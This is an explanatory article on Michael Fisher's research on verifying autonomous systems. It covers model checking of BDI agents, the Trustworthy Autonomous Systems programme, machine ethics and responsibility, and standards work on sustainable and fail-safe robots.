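# Michael Fisher's Royal Academy of Engineering Chair and His Work on Responsible Autonomous Systems

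## The 2019 award and the verification method behind it

Michael Fisher is a computer scientist at the University of Manchester who studies autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that make decisions and may act on them without human control, such as driverless cars, satellites and care robots. His field is formal verification, which uses mathematics to show that a system, or a model of it, meets a precisely stated requirement. Since 2019 he has held a Chair in Emerging Technologies from the UK's Royal Academy of Engineering, under the title "Responsible autonomous systems".

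The Royal Academy of Engineering announced nine Chairs in Emerging Technologies together, with ten years of support for each holder and just over £20 million for the whole group. The University of Manchester's *Professor Barry Lennox awarded engineering Chair* (2019), a notice about a nuclear roboticist in the same round, gives the date as 25 April 2019. Fisher was then at Liverpool, and his award was £1.3 million, according to the University of Liverpool's *Professor Michael Fisher awarded prestigious Chair in Emerging Technologies*.

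Fisher later took the chair to Manchester, most likely in 2020. His slides for a London talk in November 2019, *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics* (Fisher, 2019), still gave Liverpool as his address, and his University of Manchester profile lists an honorary Liverpool professorship from 2020 to 2023. The profile dates the chair from 2019 to 2029. Fisher writes on his personal page, *Michael Fisher*, that he spends 40% of his time on secondment to a UK government department, advising on robotics and autonomous systems.

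The Royal Academy of Engineering still states on its *Professor Michael Fisher* page that Fisher's techniques will capture and analyse the key decisions inside a robot's software, and so provide "formal proof" that such a system "will always make the safest and most ethical decisions". Fisher was more modest in 2019, saying the money would let his team speed up its investigations into ethical and responsible systems as well as safe and reliable ones.

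Most of the method was in place before the award. Fisher had developed it at Liverpool with colleagues, chiefly the computer scientist Louise Dennis, using grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funder. Later work also had mixed funding. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), by Leahy, Asgari and seven colleagues including Fisher, acknowledges support from the Academy's scheme, UK research grants and a NASA contract.

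### Separating the decisions from the control

Fisher's verification method depends on a robot design called the hybrid agent architecture, which he explains by comparison with a piloted aircraft. Feedback controllers do the job of the autopilot, which can hold the aircraft on its path, keep it level and plan a way round obstacles. A separate program, the rational agent, takes over the human pilot's decisions about where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. For each choice, the agent must have explicit reasons that an engineer can inspect.

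The split makes proof feasible. A controller deals in continuous quantities, so the situations it can meet are practically endless. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013) that the agent rarely needs the exact numbers. It needs a yes-or-no answer about whether a reading has crossed a threshold. In the satellite software described below, a component called the abstraction engine turns readings into these answers. It receives the fuel pressure in a thruster as a number and, if the number falls too low, reports to the agent that the thruster is broken.

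An older alternative, the hybrid automaton, puts decisions and physics into one model. Each state of the machine comes with equations for how quantities such as speed and position change while the machine is in it. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, a 2013 paper that was published in a journal in 2016, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues argue that this approach works poorly once the decisions become complicated. The checker often has to treat the whole system as one unit, so a small change can mean starting the verification again, and it checks a model of the software rather than the software itself. However, the hybrid automaton does cover the physics, which Fisher's method leaves to others.

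### How the agent chooses, and how a checker follows it

The agent is usually a BDI agent, a decision-making program written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is an entry in the program's store of facts, which may be wrong or out of date; a desire is a goal; an intention is a goal the program is pursuing with a plan it has committed to. In an example from Fisher, Dennis and Webster, an agent has the goal of eating. One of its plans applies only if it believes that it has money and no food. The steps are to get to a shop, buy food, go home, eat, and record the belief that it has eaten. If the agent believed it already had food, that plan would be unavailable and the program would look for another.

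Fisher's group writes such agents in a language called Gwendolen, where every plan has the form

trigger : guard ← body

A plan's trigger is an event, such as a new belief or a new goal. The guard lists what the agent must believe or have as a goal for the plan to apply, and the body lists the steps. In each cycle, the program updates its beliefs from the sensors, reads its messages, selects an intention and a plan, and carries out the next steps.

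The requirement also has to be exact, and for this the group uses temporal logic, a logic with symbols for time. □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment, now or later". To these the group adds operators for what is going on inside the agent. B *f* is true when *f* follows from the agent's beliefs, and G *f* when *f* is among its goals. I *f* is true when *f* is a goal and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it. A *f* is true when the last action to change the environment was the agent doing *f*. A requirement for a rescue robot might then read

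B found_human ⇒ ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

Once the robot believes it has found someone trapped, it must eventually either believe that the person is free or intend to free them.

An engineer would like to prove □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues instead use the belief operator to prove □B¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. This lets them do without a model of the outside world, but it is also the source of the problem with the Academy's wording.

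Model checking automatically explores every possible run of a program or model. The group's tool, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), extends an existing checker for Java programs. It executes the agent on a modified virtual machine that saves its state wherever the run could go more than one way, follows one branch, then backtracks and takes the next. AJPF also derives a second, much smaller machine from the requirement and uses it to check each run for a violation. If it finds one, it returns that run as a counterexample, showing the programmer exactly how the violation occurred. Because Gwendolen runs on Java, AJPF checks the code that would actually control the robot.

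The agent still needs something to react to, so Dennis and colleagues read the abstraction engine's code to find every fact it could pass on, then had a stand-in environment supply those facts at random each time the agent acted. The model checker, AJPF, branches at each random choice and so tries every combination, including those in which an action fails. In their cruise-control example, the combinations include the driver braking and accelerating at once. They admit that this may be going too far, although a faulty sensor could produce such a report.

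### A satellite with a broken thruster

The most instructive of their cases is a satellite that has to take up the middle position in a line of satellites. It has three thrusters, *x*, *y* and *z*, each with two fuel lines, so that it can switch lines if one ruptures. The agent counts a broken thruster as repairable if the thruster is still on its first fuel line. In plain words, these are its main plans for a break:

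| Trigger | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|
| New belief: thruster is broken | Repairable, not yet fixed once, no abort so far | Switch fuel line |
| New belief: thruster is broken | Not repairable, no abort so far | Abort the manoeuvre |
| New belief: thruster is broken | Repairable, but already marked as fixed, no abort so far | Remove the "fixed" mark and abort |
| New belief: thruster is broken | Manoeuvre already aborted | Remove the "fixed" mark |
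| Belief that thruster is broken disappears | None | Mark thruster as fixed |
| Goal: hold position | Some thruster broken, no abort so far | Wait until it is fixed, then try again |

The property to prove is that a break in thruster *x* does not stop the satellite from doing its job. That cannot be true unconditionally, so the theorem begins with four assumptions:

- *P*, planning works: □(A ask_for_route ⇒ ◇B have_route)
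- *E*, execution works: □(A follow_route ⇒ ◇B in_position)
- *C*, switching lines works: □(A change_line(*x*) ⇒ ◇¬B broken(*x*))
- *N*, no break is beyond repair: □(B broken(*x*) ⇒ □¬B aborted)

With these abbreviations, the requirement is

(*P* ∧ *E* ∧ *C* ∧ *N*) ⇒ ◇B maintaining(middle)

Suppose requesting a route always produces one, following the route always leads the agent to believe it has arrived, changing a fuel line always leads it to believe that the thruster works, and a break never causes it to abort. Then the agent will eventually believe that it is holding the middle position. AJPF confirmed this after exploring 2,890 states, which took 7 minutes 19 seconds on a dual-core MacBook.

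The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. *N*, for example, excludes the runs in which the satellite gives up. The proof is still useful because it rules out a class of programming mistakes, such as an agent switching the fuel line correctly but then failing to resume its journey. It also makes the assumptions explicit, so an engineer can dispute them, whereas a detailed model of the satellite and its surroundings would hide them in code.

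The best evidence for the method is that model checking found situations the agent had no proper plan for. The team had already tested the software in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that broke parts of the satellite on purpose, and on physical equipment in a laboratory. In one situation, news of a broken thruster arrived after the agent had already aborted. In another, a thruster failed again after a successful repair. The third and fourth plans in the table deal with these cases. Testing had missed them because they depend on information changing at an awkward moment, but model checking found them because its search is exhaustive.

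Verification slows sharply when more thrusters can fail. With no failures, checking a similar property took 33 states and 10 seconds. When the team let all three thrusters fail, the stronger theorem was too big to attempt in reasonable time, so they checked a weaker property: if planning works, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding position or that it has a broken thruster. This took 16,609 states and nearly 80 minutes. Dennis and colleagues call the slowness their most urgent problem. Fisher's answer was to keep the agent as small as possible. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, he said he hoped that 1,000 logical rules, or even 100, could replace 100,000 nodes in a statistical model (Muehlhauser, 2014).

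### Safest and most ethical, given what?

This method comes closest to justifying the word "always" in the Academy's sentence, because a successful check covers every run of the agent for the inputs that the engineers chose to include. "Safest" is harder to justify, because the satellite theorem concludes only that the agent believes the satellite is in the middle of the line. To conclude that it really is there, Dennis and colleagues must also assume that whenever the agent believes this, it is true, which somebody has to establish by analysing or testing the sensors. Similarly, they can prove that their rescue robot will either see a human or visit every square of a small grid, but to prove that it will find the human, they must assume accurate sensors, working motors and a human who does not move to another square.

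In the 2014 interview, Fisher explained that separate, lower-level modules do the planning and the agent chooses among the options they produce. A proof about the agent's choice can therefore show at most that it picked the option it judged safest among those available. The proof would still hold even if the modules had failed to produce a safer one.

Fisher's 2019 slides illustrate "most ethical" with a ranking that puts saving human life above saving animals, and saving animals above saving property. The agent sorts its options by this ranking. His team can then verify that, if the chosen action violates some ethical concern, every alternative would have violated one at least as serious. This guarantee is useful for an aircraft that has to crash-land somewhere, but it shows only that the agent obeys the ranking, not that the ranking is good. An agent with the order reversed would also pass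 model checking if the requirement were written to match.

Fisher and his co-authors wrote in 2013 that their guarantees cover a system's decisions, not its overall effects. They argued that no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can prove what an action will lead to. They also argued that we judge people in much the same way, calling their behaviour safe if they took account of the information they had and competently made the safest decision they could see. On this view, verification should rule out a robot that knowingly takes a dangerous option. A robot that causes harm because its beliefs about the world were wrong has a different fault, which needs a different remedy. Fisher told Muehlhauser that he wanted to verify a robot's intentions and beliefs as well as its behaviour, and in his 2019 slides he described the aim as being certain what the system "intends to do" and how it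 goes about it.

This reasoning seems sound as far as it goes, but the comparison with people also suggests checking more than a robot's decisions, since an examiner who licenses a pilot also tests the pilot's eyesight. Fisher's scheme allows for this. The 2019 slides assign the controllers to simulation, testing and monitoring, and the complete robot to practical trials. However, those methods yield confidence rather than proof, and the robot's safety depends on the parts they cover as well as on the part that is formally verified.

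Fisher holds that others must supply the rules. On one of the 2019 slides, he asks where requirements come from and answers "They don't!" People ask engineers to verify that a robot is safe, usable or nice, but none of these is a requirement until someone has expressed it in logic. He was blunter in his talk *Responsible Autonomy* at Lancaster University on 13 December 2017. If a listener's report quotes him accurately, he said "I don't care who writes the rules", so long as somebody writes rules that his team can then verify. The listener wondered afterwards what would happen when different governments issued different moral codes, but did not ask him. Formal verification could not settle that question, because a car could be proved to follow each country's code and still behave differently from one country to the next.

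Fisher seems less indifferent in his research record than in this remark. He helped to lead the Verifiable Autonomy project, an earlier collaboration between Liverpool, Sheffield and the University of the West of England. Its objectives included working out which ethical and legal requirements people want to verify, and handling probability and real time so that a proof could account for sensors that are right most of the time. In 2014 he could verify agents or probabilities, but not yet both together.

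Dennis and Fisher explain the method in a textbook, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (Cambridge University Press, 2023), published four years into the chair, which includes tutorials for Gwendolen. The introduction distinguishes verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the product meets the real need. The Academy's sentence does not distinguish between them. Besides satellites, the book covers the certification of unmanned aircraft and ethical decision-making, and its later chapters address the gap between the agent's beliefs and the world. One combines proofs about the agent with results from other tools about the rest of the system. Another covers runtime verification, which checks a system against its requirements while it runs, to detect when the world no longer matches the abstraction the proof relied on.

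## The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, 2020 to 2024

A proof about an agent's decisions does not cover its sensors, motors or surroundings. From 2020 Fisher worked on that wider problem within the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme, a £33 million group of projects supported by UK Research and Innovation, the government's main research funder. The programme aimed to make autonomous systems "safe, reliable, resilient, ethical and trusted", in the words of the University of York's *Trustworthy Autonomous System* page. Six large projects called Nodes each studied one aspect: resilience, trust, functionality, verifiability, security, or governance and regulation. A Hub coordinated them. It defined a system as trustworthy if its design, engineering and operation ensure good outcomes and mitigate harmful ones, a definition that *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)* (2022)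 repeats.

Fisher took part in two of the projects. The Verifiability Node, worth about £3 million, began in November 2020 under Mohammad Mousavi of King's College London, with Ana Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock of York. The Manchester team focused on high-level decisions about ethics and regulations, according to the Autonomy and Verification Network, a research network that includes Fisher and Dennis. The other project, Computational Agent Responsibility, was much smaller and included philosophers.

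### Why reliability is not enough

*Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023), published in the magazine *Computer*, explained the Node's reasoning. Fisher and Dennis were among its eleven authors. People will usually trust a conventional machine if it works reliably, but once a machine makes its own decisions, they also want to know whether those decisions are for their benefit. The article calls this property beneficiality, a term from a 2021 book chapter that Fisher wrote with Raja Chatila, Stuart Russell and others. Its example is the killer robot in the film *The Terminator*. Reliability would not make anyone trust the robot more, because its victims would be better off if it were unreliable. A more realistic example in the article is a system that secretly pollutes more than the law allows. Engineers should therefore establish that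 a robot is beneficial before they make it as reliable as possible.

Beneficiality concerns why a system acts as well as what it does, so observing its behaviour may not be enough to establish that it is beneficial. Fisher's earlier method helps because a BDI agent stores its goals explicitly and a model checker can examine them. But "our benefit" is ambiguous when people's interests conflict. A polluting car, for example, may benefit its driver while harming other people. Somebody has to decide whose benefit counts before anyone can prove that the agent pursues it.

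### Several methods for one robot

Mousavi and colleagues also argue that no single language, tool or technique can cover a whole robot, which may contain physical controllers, a neural network and a BDI agent, and may work alongside people. Their shared case studies were a firefighting drone and a robotic arm that helps a person dress. They do not specify which method would check which part of the dressing robot, but the division would probably be roughly as follows.

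Model checking would suit the agent's decisions, such as whether it always stops pulling on a sleeve when it believes the person is in pain. Simulation could test the arm in thousands of combinations of posture and fabric, far more than a volunteer would tolerate, but the results would be only as accurate as the simulator's model of cloth and bodies. Tests on the real arm would cover fewer cases but would show how accurate the simulator was. Runtime verification would then check the robot's behaviour during use. A monitor, typically a small program that engineers derive from a formal requirement, reads the robot's events as they occur and raises an alarm if they break the requirement.

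Unlike a model checker, a monitor checks only the run in progress. Because that run is real, the monitor can detect when an assumption behind a proof fails. Suppose the proof assumed that the person keeps still while the arm moves. If the person moves, the proof no longer applies, and the robot can stop or call for help. This works only if stopping is safe, which is more likely for a dressing robot than for a drone above a fire.

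Comparing the methods can also expose errors. If a simulated arm does something that the formal model rules out, either the model or the simulator is wrong. Agreement between them is weaker evidence, because both may contain the same mistake. Simulation can also give inconsistent results. Game engines, which developers of driverless cars use as simulators, are seldom deterministic, according to a paper on the University of Bristol's list of the Functionality Node's results. A car that passes a test once may therefore fail it later from the same starting conditions.

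To combine a proof about the agent with a test of the arm, engineers must also be sure that "stopped" means the same thing in both. The Node's researchers used Unifying Theories of Programming, a mathematical framework for relating notations with different meanings, and implemented it in the proof assistant Isabelle. By the time of the *Computer* article, they had combined several models of the dressing robot and were still formalising some of the newer notations.

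Their long-term vision was a "verified autonomy store", which resembles an app store for robots and robot parts. A developer would submit a component, such as a route planner, and it would have to pass checks on entry and again after every update. Each package would hold:

- the software and its design models
- models of the platforms and environments it suits
- the properties that engineers had checked
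- the evidence, including test results from later use

The store, which was still a goal in 2023, would also check whether components work together. Verification takes a lot of work, so developers would benefit greatly from reusing each other's results. But they can reuse a result only where its assumptions still hold. A planner that is safe for a drone over open moorland may be unsafe in a city. The package includes environment models to expose such differences.

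### Three rules for a road junction

Two studies from 2021 show more clearly what the Manchester researchers could verify. Both list the Node and Fisher's chair among their funders. The first, *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle* (Alves, Dennis and Fisher, 2021), covers three of the fourteen junction rules in the UK Highway Code. Rule 170 tells drivers to watch for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and wait for a safe gap. Rule 171 requires them to stop at a Stop sign and wait for a gap. Rule 172 requires them to give way to traffic on the main road at a Give Way sign or a broken white line.

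The team first translated the rules into temporal logic. In a slightly simplified form, Rule 171 became

stop_sign ⇒ □(stop U (safe_gap ∧ (safe_gap U enter)))

where *p* U *q* means that *p* stays true until *q* becomes true. If there is a Stop sign, the car stays stopped until there is a safe gap, and the gap must last until the car enters the junction.

Such translations are easy to get wrong. The published formula for Rule 172 has an "and" where it should have an "if" to match the English explanation beside it. Read literally, it requires the car to be entering a junction at every moment. The error does not undermine the results, because the team ran the checkers on other properties, which they wrote separately.

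They checked those properties first in a design and then in the agent's code. The design was a set of five timed automata (state machines with clocks) representing the car, the junction, the signs, other road users and safe gaps. The team used the model checker UPPAAL to confirm all 18 properties they tested on the design, with up to three other road users. One was that the car never enters the junction while somebody is crossing. Others concerned timing, such as the car taking at least two units of time to enter. Each check took at most a hundredth of a second. The team then wrote the agent in Gwendolen and used AJPF to confirm all 12 properties they tested on the code. One was that whenever the agent enters the junction, it believes there is a safe gap and no road user in the way. Each of these checks took between 6 and 10 seconds.

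These times are short partly because the problem is small, with one car on a grid of nine squares and no steering, speed or collision avoidance. Alves and colleagues had to invent the time limits because the Highway Code gives none. The Gwendolen agent has no clocks, so the timing results apply only to the design. More importantly, the agent receives whether a gap is safe as an input from the environment, so the proof doesn't cover judging the gap, which is most of the difficulty in Rule 170 for a human driver.

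The study shows that an agent can keep a usable record of how it applied the law. The agent's trace identifies which rule it selected and when. After an accident, an investigator could use the trace to find out whether the agent or the wording of the rule was at fault. Alves and colleagues concluded that these three rules were detailed enough to formalise with some adaptation, but did not claim the same for the rest of the Code.

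### Ethics that change with the situation

The second study deals with values instead of traffic law. An engineer can give a machine ethics by attaching numbers to outcomes, but the right numbers depend on the circumstances. For example, people want to be able to see in the evening but don't need to when they are asleep at night. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, therefore attached a condition to each set of changes to the agent's values. A context is a pair ⟨φ, *f*⟩, where φ is a logical formula and *f* is an update to those values. Whenever the agent believes φ, it applies *f*. It then passes the updated values to a separate ethical reasoner, which returns the permissible actions, and the agent picks one.

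They tried two ethical theories in an imaginary smart home that could turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house. The utilitarian reasoner adds up the value of the consequences and permits only the actions with the highest total. The Kantian reasoner follows the principle that nobody may serve merely as a means to an end:

∀*p* (means(*p*) ⇒ end(*p*))

That is, if an action affects person *p* on the way to its goal, then the goal must also be good for *p*.

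The utilitarian agent turned on the games console to keep noisy children quiet whether their parent wanted to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian agent did so only when the parent wanted to wrap presents, because the children would benefit from the presents but not from the parent watching television. However, the Kantian reasoner can only forbid actions. On a quiet evening, it allowed evacuating the house instead of turning on the lights, so the researchers let the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions that the Kantian one allowed.

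Users might change the values later, for instance if they came to disapprove of screen time, and the researchers wanted to be sure that no such change could make the house dangerous. They used AJPF to check

□(B fire ⇒ ◇A evacuate)

which means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. AJPF considered every combination and sequence of contexts, and the property held for both agents.

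Slides from the AI4Industry (2023) event describe a "Smart Home that would not evacuate". In this version of the example, safety has a value of 10, while leaving the house and turning on the lights each have a value of −1. People can leave only if they can see, and being able to see is worth 2 or nothing, depending on the context. The agent may act only if the consequences are positive on balance and it intends no negative one. With these values, two things could stop it from acting. If sight is worth nothing, the agent would count turning on the lights as purely negative, although nobody can escape in the dark. Leaving the house also counts as a negative consequence, so the agent is not allowed to intend it. Each value seems reasonable by itself, which is a good reason to check them together, even when the right decision looks obvious. In the 2021 study, leaving no longer has a negative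 value when there is a fire.

Dennis and colleagues added an ethics statement to the study, in which they asked whose values the engineers collect, whom they leave out, and what happens if the encoding is wrong. They also warned that the same technique could produce context-dependent unethical behaviour. Three years later, Dennis and Fisher (2024) wrote in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that they had not yet systematically tried to work out what verifying ethical reasoning means in general, and that asking stakeholders for their values is not enough to guarantee a correct system.

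### Giving a robot responsibilities

Fisher ran the Computational Agent Responsibility project with Dennis and two philosophers, Helen Beebee of Leeds and Ann Whittle of Manchester. It lasted from 31 January 2022 to 30 June 2024 and was worth £284,918, according to the University of Leeds' project page. The team started from the view that labels such as good and bad or right and wrong are too simple for high-level decisions by autonomous systems, according to the University of Manchester's project page.

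Suppose a care robot's patient refuses to take a pill. Forcing the pill on the patient is wrong and leaving the room is permissible, but the robot can't work out from those labels alone that it should come back in an hour, or tell a nurse if the patient refuses again. It could if it had a responsibility for the patient's medication. That responsibility lasts beyond a single action and gives the robot new goals when circumstances change, and the robot can hand it over to somebody else.

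Philosophers distinguish forward-looking responsibility, which means having charge of something, from backward-looking responsibility, which means being answerable for what has already happened. The team wanted to use responsibilities "as a driver for agent decisions and actions", which is the forward-looking sense, though they also hoped for better explanations of what an agent had done. They wanted a framework that philosophers could justify, programmers could implement and engineers could verify.

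The project page lists no papers and presents no finished framework. The debate around the project is easier to follow in *Formalising Responsibility* (2023), the Computational Agent Responsibility Project's book of abstracts from its September 2023 workshop in Manchester. Brian Logan of Aberdeen, for example, proposed defining responsibility by what an agent has the power to bring about or prevent. Under his definitions, forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility are equivalent. Beebee and Fisher led the closing discussion.

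Researchers outside the project were also studying how much of the concept of responsibility a computer can handle. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) separates causal responsibility, where an agent's actions contributed to an outcome, from agentive responsibility, where the agent also knew they could or would do so. The paper leaves out moral responsibility, the kind that merits praise or blame, because there is no agreement on its criteria. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) nevertheless argues that any ethical artificial agent should be able to assign responsibility to itself and others, so that it can make amends.

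Pekka Mäkelä, a philosopher at Helsinki, argued in his workshop talk against trying to build a robot that bears moral responsibility as a person does. Such a robot would fill the "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine causes harm and no human seems to be at fault, but Mäkelä doubted the approach would be fruitful. He preferred to formalise the rules that give people and institutions their roles and tasks.

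Researchers at the University of York took a similar view. Their project's page, *About the Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS) project*, describes two tasks. Tracing means following a system's decision back, as far as possible, to the decisions of its designers, engineers, operators or users. Allocating means giving each of them duties over the system's life and working out in advance who would be legally liable or morally responsible. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) develops the idea further. It proposes a formula that gives each party in the deployment chain a share of responsibility for a harm, according to what it contributed and could have foreseen, and assigns the remainder to institutions.

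The objection seems right about blame, because a robot cannot pay compensation and someone injured by a driverless car needs a person or company to claim against. The objection is much weaker when a robot is only in charge of a task, which is all the forward-looking aim requires. The two approaches could even complement each other, since a record of the agent's duties and beliefs would make York's tracing easier. Using the word "responsibility" for robots still carries a risk, because a manufacturer could point to the robot's responsibilities to distract attention from its own.

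### What the programme delivered

Some of the programme's work extended beyond universities. The Verifiability Node contributed to IEEE standards on transparency and fail-safe design. The Hub started a Syllabus Lab to help train engineers, after employers reported difficulty finding people with the right skills. York and Southampton worked with NHS hospitals on DAISY, a prototype robot-assisted system for assessing emergency patients.

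At a programme meeting in September 2021, researchers from all parts of TAS discussed a harder problem, how to specify what a trustworthy system should do. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), who did not include Fisher, published the results in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*. They point out that proof, testing and monitoring all depend on a specification, and that writing one for an autonomous system is still more of a craft than a science. The Highway Code again supplies examples. Rule 163 tells a driver who has overtaken to move back "as soon as you can but do not cut in", which is clear enough to a person but nearly useless to a machine. Another rule forbids pulling out so as to make another driver slow down, and specifying it requires assumptions about what the other driver will do.

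Other systems had different problems. Engineers can specify each robot in a swarm, but they care about the behaviour that emerges from the whole group. A medical system can score well by exploiting an irrelevant feature of the scans, as some did when detecting COVID-19. The paper sets out ten challenges of this kind and leaves the formal logic until researchers better understand what they need to specify. This suggests that the three junction rules were among the easier things to specify.

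The same problem appears in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2025 paper from the national research network Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) and the European Trustworthy AI Association. The paper draws lessons from TAS and similar programmes abroad. It finds broad agreement on principles such as transparency, fairness and human oversight, but a persistent gap between those principles and daily practice. Missing specifications still make verification difficult, and moving the methods of programmes like TAS into mainstream industry "remains a significant challenge".

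The paper covers AI in general and does not assess the Verifiability Node separately, so it cannot show how far Fisher's methods have spread. It is unlikely to be too harsh on TAS, though, since Responsible AI UK's chief executive, Sarvapali Ramchurn, previously directed the TAS Hub. It credits the Hub's projects with showing that systems become more trustworthy and usable when experts in the field help design them, and asks how to create a lasting international equivalent of the Hub.

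## Sustainability, standards and responsible robotics, 2022 to 2025

A robot can make every decision correctly and still do harm, because somebody has to mine its materials, supply its electricity and dispose of it. Fisher took up this problem during the TAS programme. In *Sustainable engineering* (2022), an article for the University of Manchester's policy blog, he began with the UK's plans for net zero, the point at which a country adds no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than it removes. The plans relied heavily on new technology. Fisher quoted a Royal Society report according to which digital technologies could provide nearly a third of the emissions cuts the UK needed within ten years. He observed that specialists in AI, robotics and digital technology all agreed that more of these technologies were needed.

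He objected that these technologies also harm the environment. Making robots, sensors and chips uses minerals and energy, and carelessly written software can send huge amounts of data to a distant server and store it there. He concluded that people should use such technology only where its benefits far outweigh the environmental harm from producing, deploying, maintaining and decommissioning it. For example, even though wind power is clean, the owner of a robot that services offshore turbines would have to compare the harm from the robot's batteries, transport out to sea and eventual scrapping with what it saves, such as boat trips by a repair crew.

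The principle is sensible but hard to apply as it stands. Fisher gave no figures for any robot's footprint, and he did not explain how large the margin should be or how to weigh carbon against other kinds of benefit, such as keeping a worker out of danger.

He was more specific about software. He wanted developers to:

- use algorithms that need little energy, time and data
- transfer less data
- rely less on cloud servers and on work spread across many computers
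- where possible, let software repair or reconfigure itself, which avoids reinstalling it

Self-repair poses a problem for the methods in Fisher's older work, because a proof covers only the program that the model checker examined. A program that has repaired itself must be verified again.

### The British guide and its predecessor

The UK already had a guide to robot ethics, BS 8611, *Robots and robotic devices*, published in 2016 by the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body. Researchers who later worked at Manchester helped to produce it. The guide covers ethical hazards, which BSI defines as including psychological, social and environmental hazards as well as physical ones. For instance, a care robot that never bumps into anyone could still deceive a confused patient. A new edition replaced the original on 27 March 2023 and includes guidance on controlling a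 robot's design throughout its lifecycle.

In early 2021 Fisher drafted a proposal for a separate guide on sustainability. The roboticist Alan Winfield welcomed it in Robohub's *On sustainable robotics* (2021) and reported strong support from BSI's robotics committee. Winfield and his colleagues had already defined responsible robotics to include repair and recycling, with the aim of "the most benefit to society and the least harm to the environment". Winfield wrote that a sustainable robot must be made from sustainable materials, use little energy, and be easy to repair and recycle. He thought its purpose mattered too, and doubted that anyone would call a robot designed to spray pesticides sustainable.

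By January 2022 Fisher was chairing the BSI committee that was drafting the guide. The plan, BSI's *BS XXXX Guide to the Sustainable Design and Application of Robotic Systems*, divides a robot's life into seven stages:

| Stage | Examples of what the guide would address |
|---|---|
| Production and fabrication | Minerals, energy, modular parts |
| Deployment and placement | Energy and environmental effects of putting the robot in place |
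| Normal activity | Energy use, pollution, efficient software, AI that does not rely on "brute force" |
| Failures and maintenance | Cleaning materials, backup parts, repair versus replacement |
| Disposal and decommissioning | Recognising the end of useful life, adding up the resources the robot consumed |
| Recycling and reconfiguration | Tracking components, resetting learned behaviour before resale |
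| Clean-up and long-term effects | Contamination, plants that have grown over the robot |

BSI gives two reasons for a separate document. Although sustainability could come under BS 8611 as an ethical concern, it has too many aspects to cover there. Developers would also benefit from having the relevant parts of existing rules on materials, energy and pollution in one place.

The plan's structure comes from machinery safety, where designers first try to remove a hazard, then guard against what remains, and finally inform users about it. For example, the designer of an underwater robot that might crash and scatter battery cells over a fragile habitat could choose less harmful batteries, enclose them in a stronger case, and tell the operator how to recover the wreck.

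BSI does not appear to have published the guide by late 2026. Its notice still has the placeholder "BS XXXX" instead of a number, and the guide is missing from *AMT/10/1*, BSI's list of work by the subcommittee responsible for BS 8611. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025), which Fisher co-wrote, still called the guide "proposed" in November 2025. The guide therefore imposes no requirements yet, and even the finished version would only make recommendations. The plan for it sets no limits on energy, waste or materials.

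### Failing safely when a machine decides

The IEEE, an international professional body for engineers, published a fail-safe standard that Fisher worked on, IEEE 7009-2024, on 5 July 2024. It had authorised the project in June 2017, according to IEEE's *P7009* (2017). Danit Gal first chaired the working group, and Ken Wallace later took over. Fisher was a member and still lists the standard among his outputs, but a group of volunteers produced it jointly.

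A conventional machine can often fail safely by stopping. A lift that starts to fall, for instance, clamps itself to its rails. Stopping may be the wrong choice for an autonomous system, since a driverless car that halts is safer in a car park than in the fast lane of a motorway. The system has to choose a response that suits its situation, and the fault may have disabled something it needs to choose. In *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), Fisher and seven co-authors traced failures to worn parts, environmental stress and inadequate models of the environment, which can cause a robot to fail even when nothing is broken.

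IEEE's public description of the standard does not define failing safely. The closest wording comes from a follow-on project, IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, which is about intervening when a system behaves abnormally and aims to preserve "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". On that reading, a robot fails safely if the danger to people and their surroundings stays acceptable, even if the robot abandons its job. Robustness instead means continuing to work, perhaps less well, when a part develops a fault or an input is wrong, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2024 workshop that Fisher attended.

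IEEE (2024) describes the standard as a baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms in a "robust, transparent, and accountable manner". Wallace, introducing the literature behind the standard in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, calls it a "requirement-based framework", so a developer who adopts it has requirements to meet as well as advice to consider. At a minimum, this should mean working out how the system can fail, designing a response to each failure, and keeping evidence that a user or regulator can check.

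An earlier description of the standard, preserved in StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, included a way to test how safely a system fails and to certify the result "on a scale from weak to strong". IEEE left this out of the published standard's scope.

#### A drone that loses a sensor

Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS. If it loses its signal, it must retrace its path and land. Suppose instead that its forward distance sensor fails 200 metres into a tunnel. Cutting the motors would make it fall, and a damaged drone could start a fire. Hovering would only postpone the fall until the battery ran out, and flying on could mean hitting a wall or a person. Its best option is probably to go back the way it came, because that route was clear on the way in. If it doesn't have enough battery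 or enough working sensors to follow the route, it should land where it is.

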